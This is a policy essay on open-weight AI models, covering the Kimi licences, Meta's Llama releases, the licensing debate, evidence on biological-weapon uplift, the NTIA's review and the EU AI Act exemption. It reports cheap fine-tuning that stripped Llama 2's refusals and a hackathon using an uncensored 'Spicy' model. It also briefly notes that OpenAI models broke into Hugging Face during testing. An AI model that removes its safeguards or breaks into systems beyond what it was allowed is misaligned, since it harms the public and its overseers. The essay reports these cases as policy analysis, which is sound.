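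A dispute in March 2026 showed how such a term can work. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that less than a day later, a developer noticed an identifier in the software's responses that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Cursor's reported revenue was above the threshold, and Moonshot at first raised concerns about a breach. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi, but one of its executives said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used Kimi through another company "as part of an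 authorized commercial partnership".

The dispute was resolved without going to court. Cursor was easy to identify and had a reputation to protect, and the two sides had a commercial relationship. None of this would be true of an anonymous person using Kimi to write malware. The disputed licence term also had nothing to do with safety.

Kimi K3 followed in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) covers the weights and training code free of charge. But a business that sells access to models running on its own machines needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause did not keep K3 off the market, as seven providers were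 already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. It may have limited price competition, since most of them charged the same as Moonshot.

Moonshot's motive is understandable, because a developer that has paid to train a model may see cloud companies earn more from it than it does. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative cites figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, showing that open models account for 20 per cent of AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, but only 4 per cent of revenue. Open-source software companies have long had the same complaint about cloud companies, and some also responded with licences that the Initiative would not approve.

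Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". The Initiative welcomes open weights as an improvement on closed models but says they fall short. Developers who build on someone else's weights inherit that developer's decisions about data and training, usually without knowing what they were. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a few developers make these decisions for a great many people. The Initiative has approved the licences of half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report, but it warns that this does not make them open-source AI. Even if Moonshot dropped its clause on cloud companies, K3 would not qualify as open-source AI without a full account of its training data.

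## Meta's Llama models and the dispute over evidence

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023. EleutherAI and others had published large models before, but Meta had enough money and computers to compete with OpenAI and Google. Over the rest of the year, senators, protesters and think tanks joined the debate over Meta's releases, and a disagreement among researchers became a quarrel between two camps. Each camp accused the other, with some justification at the time, of having no evidence.

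### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone had put them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Stability AI's image generator had also leaked the year before, but Stability AI was a start-up. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) quotes Vice's judgment that LLaMA was the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. Meta said it would keep sharing its research.

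Others quickly built on the leaked model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes how a Stanford group spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, hoping to recreate ChatGPT. The group took its chatbot, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code for reproducing it stayed on GitHub. Later research suggested that such imitations fall well short of the models they imitate.

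On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, demanded an explanation from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their US Senate letter (2023), they argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, because it had done so little to prevent this, and that the company seemed not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They also wrote that, when asked for a note in which someone's son begs for money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused but LLaMA wrote it.

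This comparison was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, whereas Meta had given researchers a raw model without that training. Swindlers can also write a short begging letter without a language model. The senators made a stronger point when they wrote that criminals would always be able to get copies of LLaMA. They conceded much of the case for openness, including that outsiders can find and fix vulnerabilities and that a few corporations might otherwise dominate AI. Most of their questions were reasonable, such as how many researchers had received the weights, why an API would not have been enough, and whether Meta had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

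Open-source developers still took the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the two senators' subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. His testimony made it easy to suspect that OpenAI, whose models were closed, was helping to write rules against open ones.

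Some veterans of open source thought they had won this argument long ago. Irving Wladawsky-Berger led IBM's adoption of Linux in 2000 and before that co-chaired a committee that advised the US president on computing. In *Are Open AI Models Safe?*, Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recalls that the committee set up a panel in 1999 on open-source software for supercomputers, including those that mattered to national security. The panel reported a year later that open code might be more secure, since more programmers could look for bugs and hidden trap doors. He regarded the safety of open AI models as the same question. But the panel was concerned with flaws that endanger the people who run the software, while the senators were worried about a model that works exactly as a fraudster wants, which more inspection does not prevent.

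### Llama 2 and the protest outside Meta

In July Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence. It also published a statement of support for its "open approach" (Meta, 2023). The signatories included professors in India and the United States, the head of an African internet-policy group, and executives of Scale AI and Databricks, which sell services to AI developers. By late September, Meta was claiming 30 million downloads, according to the news story *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'*.

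This time Meta had trained a chat version to refuse dangerous requests. In October 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety organisation, reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed these refusals from the version with 13 billion weights by fine-tuning it for less than $200, and that the model kept its general abilities. Some of the same researchers then did this, on a similar budget and a single graphics chip, to the largest version, which had 70 billion weights and had cost Meta millions of dollars to train. Afterwards it refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

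So anyone with $200 and some skill could remove Meta's safeguards. Meta had in any case published the base version of Llama 2, which it had never trained to refuse in this way. These experiments did not show that Llama 2 could do much harm without the safeguards, but many people on both sides confused that question with whether the safeguards could be removed. Other researchers have since tried to design safeguards that are harder to remove.

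On 29 September protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) quotes their organiser, Holly Elmore, as objecting that Meta, unlike other leading laboratories, planned to keep publishing its models' weights. The announcement *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation* called on Meta to stop publishing them and to take responsibility for harm its models caused. An IEEE Spectrum report, reposted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, says open-source AI has become a "lightning rod" for disagreement about the technology's dangers.

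The announcement called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe". One sympathiser objected before the protest, because most people working on AI safety did not think current models were anywhere near as dangerous as the ones they feared. The sympathiser suggested protesting against Meta's policy of releasing weights, because later models might be dangerous. This was good advice, since people who tried Llama 2 and found it harmless could easily conclude that the protesters were wrong about everything.

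### Licensing and the "Dislightenment"

Two months before the protest, Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that governments regulate the most capable models. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They used "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that could endanger public safety, for instance by letting a person without expertise design a biological weapon. They argued that such models would be hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of deployed models, and models spread quickly.

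Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement. The strictest option was a licence, which a company would need before deploying a frontier model widely and perhaps before training one. Governments already license airlines, drug manufacturers and banks in a similar way. Anderljung and colleagues would have required licences only for the riskiest activities.

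They called open-sourcing AI "an important public good" but thought developers might have to delay open-sourcing frontier models. They compared this to computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the affected company has released a fix. But a security embargo ends when the fix is ready, usually within months, and no one knew what would count as a fix for a model that could help make a weapon, or whether one would ever exist.

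Jeremy Howard of fast.ai had been unsure in 2019 whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2, but by 2023 he no longer had such doubts. In May 2023 a large group of AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling for the prevention of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. Howard then reviewed the licensing proposal critically and was thanked for his feedback. Howard (2023) expanded his review into an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which went much further than a review normally would.

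Howard argued that developers can't make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as manufacturers can't make a computer or a pen incapable of harm. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore keep the models from the public and let people use only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The staff of a few companies would still have the full model, which can do much more. If AI became extremely powerful, everyone who wanted power would try to get the weights by stealing them, spending the $100 million or so that a model like GPT-4 cost, or rising to the top of a company or agency that had them. He feared that the winners could become stronger than any state and that only violence would dislodge them.

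He argued that if progress in AI levelled off, licensing would be unnecessary and somewhat harmful. If AI became the most powerful technology in history, the case the proposal was meant for, licensing would hand it to a small elite. He compared the choice to the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. He called the loss of those gains "Dislightenment".

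Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI. They could hold users liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. He thought that if benchtop DNA printers could produce a pathogen, securing them would be easier than policing every computer. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he restated the distinction as the difference between releasing a model (handing over its weights and code) and deploying it (putting it to use).

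One of the licensing proposal's lead authors later complained that Howard had ignored what the paper conceded. The complaint is largely justified. The paper's section on its own weaknesses lists the risks that licensing could centralise power, that governments could abuse their authority, and that companies could capture the regulator. Yet Howard calls the imbalance of power a "gaping problem" that the proposal fails to address. The lead author also thought Howard was needlessly hostile in comparing the proposal to the counter-Enlightenment and to "elite panic", the tendency of the powerful to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a crisis.

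Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments could intervene against abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk systems, but neither measure would give outsiders the full version of a frontier model, which was what Howard cared about. The lead author accepted in hindsight that the paper should have said more about centralisation, but doubted that this would have placated Howard, who seemed to find licensing morally outrageous. By the lead author's account, Anderljung and colleagues asked Howard in an online seminar whether he would still favour publishing an AI that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the vote, and he replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb.

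That exchange comes closer to the real disagreement than either text does. If Howard is right about what AI is like, licensing does much harm and little good. But policymakers have to allow for the possibility that he is wrong, and he did not say what he would do in that case. His opponents also did not explain who would restrain a licensed company whose AI had become more powerful than the regulator.

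Two of Howard's factual claims have held up less well than others. He thought governments could not limit training, because people could pool their home computers over the internet, and the world's gamers owned more graphics chips than AI companies used. But the strongest open models of 2026 come from companies with large data centres. He also held that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Howard could answer that testing a model is using it, but then regulating use would mean regulating what developers do in private, which he had hoped to avoid.

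### A case for exceptions, and Mozilla's reply

In the autumn of 2023 Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and her colleagues made a narrower argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They agreed that openness had so far done more good than harm, and stated in a footnote that they were not claiming any existing model was too risky. They mainly recommended that developers assess each highly capable model before release, and that developers and governments accept that some should stay closed, "at least initially". A model might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

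They doubt that openness would help defenders secure AI as much as it helps them secure ordinary software. Finding out why a model misbehaves takes a long time, and the remedy is often uncertain. Even when a developer has a fix, the flaw may survive in the many products that other companies have already built on the model.

Seger and colleagues also broke the argument about power into parts. People who say open models "democratise" AI may mean that more people can help develop it, that more people can use it, that its profits will reach more people, or that the public will have more say in decisions about it. Publishing weights helps most with development, but outsiders still lack the computers to train leading models. It also makes AI cheaper to use and puts competitive pressure on large companies. It does very little to give the public a say. The company alone decides whether to publish,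 and publishing can strengthen it, because it can adopt other people's improvements and hire programmers who already know its tools.

This usefully corrects the idea that Meta was giving away power. It does not fully answer Howard, because a firm that relies on an API can lose access at any time, unlike one that has the weights. The paper's proposed alternatives have the same weakness. They include special APIs for researchers, and downloads for vetted people, with a hidden fingerprint in each copy. The paper acknowledges that developers might favour friendly researchers, and suggests that an independent body decide who gets access. It also warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

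On 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, defending open models. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The statement acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models and that careless developers can misapply them, but argues that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

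Few safety researchers believed that. The paper by Seger and colleagues is mostly about options between fully open and fully closed, and Mozilla did not claim that developers should publish every future model regardless of what it could do. Someone could have signed Mozilla's statement and also accepted the paper's main recommendation. The two groups disagreed about what to do when nobody knew how dangerous the next models would be. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to investigate before releasing a model because they could not reverse a release. Mozilla's signatories feared that hasty rules would entrench the biggest companies, which might be just as hard to reverse.

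Other writers had no interest in common ground. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries divides his opponents into companies that want to keep out competitors and "well intentioned extremists", some of whom he compares to the Unabomber. He worked at the Linux company Red Hat when Microsoft's leaders were calling Linux a cancer, and he sees warnings about open AI as the same sales pitch. He refuses to debate people who expect AI to cause extinction, because no formula supports their probabilities. That is true, but he has no formula for his own confidence that more open AI will make the world safer, and both claims needed experimental evidence.

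### The evidence on biological weapons

Biological weapons became the main test because a single successful attack could kill millions of people, and because researchers could at least measure whether a model gave useful advice. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn looked up every source on biological risk that Seger and colleagues had cited. In *Propaganda or Science*, posted in November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, 1a3orn concluded that none gave good evidence for restricting open models. The best were statements by Anthropic about tests whose data outsiders could not see. The others ultimately relied on one classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics, with no comparison group using a search engine instead.

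A new experiment with the same defect had just appeared in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (2023), by Anjali Gopal and colleagues, a group around the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. They invited 17 people to a hackathon and told them to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have reconstructed. Participants spent at most a few hours asking two versions of Llama 2 openly malicious questions. The version with Meta's safeguards usually refused. The "Spicy" version, fine-tuned to answer anything, gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues inferred that publishing more capable models in future would spread the means to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards were at release.

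The two versions differed only in whether they would answer, so comparing them measured the effect of removing the refusals. The $200 experiments had already shown that refusals were easy to remove. To learn whether an open model makes an attack more likely, the organisers also needed a comparison group with internet access but no model. That group might have found much less, or it might have found just as much, since much of what the participants were looking for was in published papers.

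The critic 1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on AI safety, had funded almost all the papers the essay criticised. 1a3orn accused the foundation of supporting research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts. A funder's preferences are a good reason to insist on a control group, but they do not make a finding false, just as Meta's business interests do not make its arguments for openness false.

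Two studies with control groups followed in January 2024. At RAND, an American research organisation, Christopher Mouton and colleagues had small teams play terrorists planning a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts rated the feasibility of every plan somewhere between untenable and problematic, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of team.

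OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists got a version that did not refuse to answer. Judges scored the answers out of ten, and average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people on each side of each comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. OpenAI, which sells access to GPT-4, called the result inconclusive.

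These studies were better evidence than the hackathon, and they suggested that the models of 2023 gave would-be attackers little help beyond what the internet offered. They are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One of these models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In a small trial Anthropic ran before its release, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. In another test from 2025, expert virologists correctly answered 22 per cent of difficult practical questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 44 per cent.

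Results from real laboratories have been less alarming. In the summer of 2025 a research group called Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the model users did slightly better on most individual tasks. Novices evidently need practical skill that good written advice does not quickly provide. But the models in that trial are more than a year old, and a trained biologist might benefit more from them than a beginner.

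Most of this newer evidence comes from closed models, whose developers can still filter requests. It matters to the dispute over open models because they are not far behind. If Scott Alexander is right that they lag by about six months, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4 by the end of 2025. The early critics were right that safety researchers had claimed more than they had shown, but that is no longer much of a reason to dismiss the danger.

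### Marginal risk

In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 23 colleagues proposed a way to make such studies more informative. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asks for a model's marginal risk. An analyst would work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
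3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the extra risk that open models create.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups try to obtain a dangerous virus. With only the internet and textbooks, 10 succeed, and with an open model as well, 12 do. The model's marginal risk is the two extra successes. A study without an internet-only group would count all 12 and make the model look six times as dangerous as it is. If the same groups could already reach 11 successes with a closed model, publishing the open one would add only one. Better defences also lower the marginal risk. If companies that make DNA to order screened customers well enough to stop half of all attempts at the last stage, the two extra successes would fall to one.

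Applying the same steps leads to different conclusions for different harms. A fluent email helps a fraudster only if it also gets past spam filters and persuades the victim, and fraudsters could already write fluent emails. But few people could make convincing fake sexual images before open image generators, and the victims have almost no defence once the images circulate. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps, so the size of the marginal risk was still unknown in many areas. They were criticising the evidence and did not claim that the risk was zero.

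Bengio and colleagues object in their 2026 report that small increments accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises the number of successful groups by 10 per cent. The first release takes it from 10 in 1,000 to 11, which hardly seems a reason to withhold anything. After ten releases the number is about 26. Every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added very little, much as OpenAI did when it published the full GPT-2.

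The framework of Kapoor and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because its second step is to assess the risk that would exist without any open models. An analyst who follows it faithfully would compare the tenth model with a world that has none. In practice, a developer is tempted to compare its model with whatever people can already download. That comparison is sensible for the developer's own decision, since withholding the tenth model will not remove the other nine, but it is wrong for a government deciding on a policy for all ten. The baseline also rises as closed models improve, so an open model that merely matches them may appear to add no risk even when both are dangerous. Regulators could deal with this by setting an absolute limit on how much help a public model may give, alongside any estimate of marginal risk.

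### The US government's decision to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the study and invited public comments in February 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that broad regulation of open models on the basis of "speculative risks" could undermine democratic values. Mozilla (2024) promised a submission that would challenge "claims of 'unknown unknown' security risks", and joined CDT in urging great caution about any regulation of publication.

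The NTIA published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. It adopted the idea of marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence about what open models can do, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed one. Possible responses included limits on access to the weights.

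Open-source advocates welcomed the decision, and it was reasonable on the evidence of mid-2024. It also gave safety researchers a government that would test models and might change its policy, as they had asked. But if officials learn that an open model is dangerous only after its release, they can restrict only later models. The NTIA's plan therefore depended on testing models before publication, or on using closed models as an early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do.

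The plan lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its requirement that developers report on their most powerful models. That July, his administration's AI plan encouraged companies to publish open models. The Commerce Department still tests some open models, including DeepSeek's, but does so after anyone can download them.

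## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union had already adopted a law that covers open models, the AI Act, by July 2024, when the NTIA advised the US government to wait for evidence. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The proposal set strict rules for companies that sold software for screening job applicants, for instance, but none for a model until somebody put it to such a use. This suited open-source developers, who publish components and seldom know what other people build with them.

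### The drafts that alarmed open-source groups

In 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to directly regulate "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. Developers would have to manage risks, document their work, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, even if they gave their models away.

Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), by the policy researcher Alex Engler, explains why the two exemptions in this draft would not have helped. One covered models used only for research, but open-source developers generally want people to use what they make. The other covered developers who banned misuse and prevented it, but nobody can prevent misuse of a model that strangers run on their own machines. Engler imagined a company suing volunteer developers after a product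 it had built on their model caused a disaster. He wanted lawmakers to go back to regulating applications. Google gives money to Brookings, but Engler objected that the draft would strengthen companies like Google.

The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for rules on general-purpose systems since 2021. It argued that only the original developer could test and correct such a system thoroughly. If the law ignored developers, it said, small European firms that built on American models would be liable for faults they could neither see nor repair. This argument is strongest for closed models, which such firms cannot examine or retrain.

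Parliament was drafting its own rules for "foundation models" when LAION, a German non-profit whose image dataset had helped to train Stable Diffusion, objected in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* on 28 April 2023. The letter's supporters included the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies, and well-known researchers such as Jürgen Schmidhuber and Bernhard Schölkopf. LAION asked for rules that open-source researchers could reasonably comply with and requirements proportionate to a model's actual risk. It also wanted public supercomputers where scientists could test the highest-risk systems in "a sandbox environment with robust security controls". That request brought LAION closer to the safety groups than the rest of the letter suggests, because someone would have to decide which systems were too risky to test elsewhere.

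Parliament adopted its position in June. Its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede a law's binding articles, said open-source components would be exempt. But Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* pointed out that the binding text left models out of the exemption.

On 26 July GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future, a European think tank, replied with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They made five requests:

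- Define "AI components", a term that Parliament had used without explaining it.
- Confirm that developing open components together and posting them in a public repository does not bring developers under the Act.
- Have the new AI Office, which would coordinate enforcement, work with open-source developers.
- Let researchers test their systems in real-world conditions, within limits.
- Set duties for foundation models in proportion to their use and the way people develop them.

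The most convincing objections to Parliament's draft were practical. Parliament wanted every developer to run a quality-management system, which normally requires a finished product and staff who know the law. It also wanted developers to keep documents for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal entity. EleutherAI also said it could not report all the required figures on energy use, because it trained on other people's computers and the owners considered some of the figures secret. The draft would also have treated each of the more than 5,000 variants and partly trained versions of EleutherAI's Pythia models as a separate model, with its own tests and paperwork.

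The joint paper was less persuasive about independent audits. It said many models don't need them, partly because outside experts can already examine open models. But nobody may actually inspect a given model, and a volunteer who does may not look for ways to misuse it. Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?*, quoted an AI expert who thought open source was incompatible with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse.

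The six organisations still proposed basic duties for every foundation model on the market, including technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review.

### France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, while Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up a few months old, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Mistral published its models' weights. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers.

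The three governments were asking for less regulation than GitHub and Hugging Face had requested. The dispute had shifted from volunteers who could not afford lawyers toward whether Europe should hold back its own companies. Safety groups and many members of Parliament insisted on binding rules for at least the most powerful models. The open-source groups that had accepted such rules in July held a position between theirs and Mistral's.

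The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. It kept binding rules for all general-purpose models, exempted most open models from some of those rules, and added heavier duties for models above a threshold well beyond anything Mistral had published. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and launched its most capable model without publishing the weights. It kept releasing other models openly, but its interests had clearly always differed from EleutherAI's.

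### What the final rule requires

The second paragraph of *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators, or for companies that build on their model, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

The exemption leaves two duties in place. The developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets authors and publishers forbid data mining of their work, and must publish a summary of the training data. Recital 104 of the Act explains that releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright. Open-source purists make the same complaint about models released as weights alone.

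The exemption disappears if a model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the additional duties, which are the same for open and closed models.

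| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, including simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
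| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the model against intruders | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so this model takes about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24, operations. That is below the compute threshold, so if the licence qualifies, the developer writes a copyright policy, publishes the training-data summary and posts the weights.

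Another developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and releases it under the same licence. Training takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many, so the exemption does not apply. The developer must notify the Commission, produce all the documentation, have people attack the model to find its dangers, and reduce any systemic risks. It can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, but it must base that argument on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

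Some of these duties fit open models badly. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them, and developers who cannot see how people use a model will miss many of the incidents they are supposed to report. Developers therefore have to do most of their risk reduction before release.

The number of training operations is also a crude measure of danger. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, a model that uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet R1 was close to the best closed models when it came out. The Commission could designate such a model, but people would have downloaded it before the Commission recognized the need.

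### Which models count as open

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that settled several questions the Act had left vague. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This resolved EleutherAI's complaint, because its largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations to train, a fifth of the minimum.

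Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify as free and open-source if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a user reaches a certain size. Llama would therefore not qualify for the exemption because of Meta's threshold of 700 million monthly users, and Kimi K3 would not qualify because of Moonshot's clause on cloud companies. Charging for a model also disqualifies it, and earning money from technical support or other services tied to the model can too, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 103*.

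The Commission was more tolerant of restrictions meant to protect people. A licence may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. A model with a narrow list of banned uses might therefore be open source under EU law but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Unlike that definition, the Act also does not require developers to publish the training code.

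According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, people who modify a model become responsible for it as developers only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule usually spares both a hobbyist who adapts a model to Basque and someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result.

The Commission also approved a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on the models. Mistral signed the code, but Meta, then the largest Western publisher of open weights, refused.

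### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and ask them to withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Recalling an open model does not remove the copies others have already downloaded, so the threat of a fine has to deter violations before publication.

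A law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 or later, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no change to the open-source exemption. The law also banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including applications built on open image models, whatever the licence.

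The AI Office prefers to start by talking to developers, and it has few staff to do more than that. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents.

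Uuk (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three safety groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing. Such checks matter especially for open models near the threshold, because a developer could keep the exemption by reporting slightly less computation than it used.

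### What each side got and the case for tiered release

The open-source groups did well, although lawmakers rejected their request that posting a model in a public repository should not bring its developer under the Act. Even a volunteer group that charges nothing must produce the copyright policy and the data summary if its model is large enough. But open models below the threshold are exempt from the technical documentation and risk assessment that the July paper had accepted for models on the market. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions, so the heavier duties fall on organisations that can afford lawyers. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the exemptions but warns that they "are not blank cheques".

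Safety groups won the principle that an open licence does not excuse the developer of a very capable model from testing it, but not a clear standard for when such a model is too dangerous to publish. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but they largely judge for themselves whether they have done enough.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants to fill this gap. Its paper *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds and testing methods, and that developers publish an advanced model's weights only if there is credible evidence that the model's dangers are under control. More capable models would face stricter conditions. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel suggest that some weights might eventually be released only to verified users for approved purposes.

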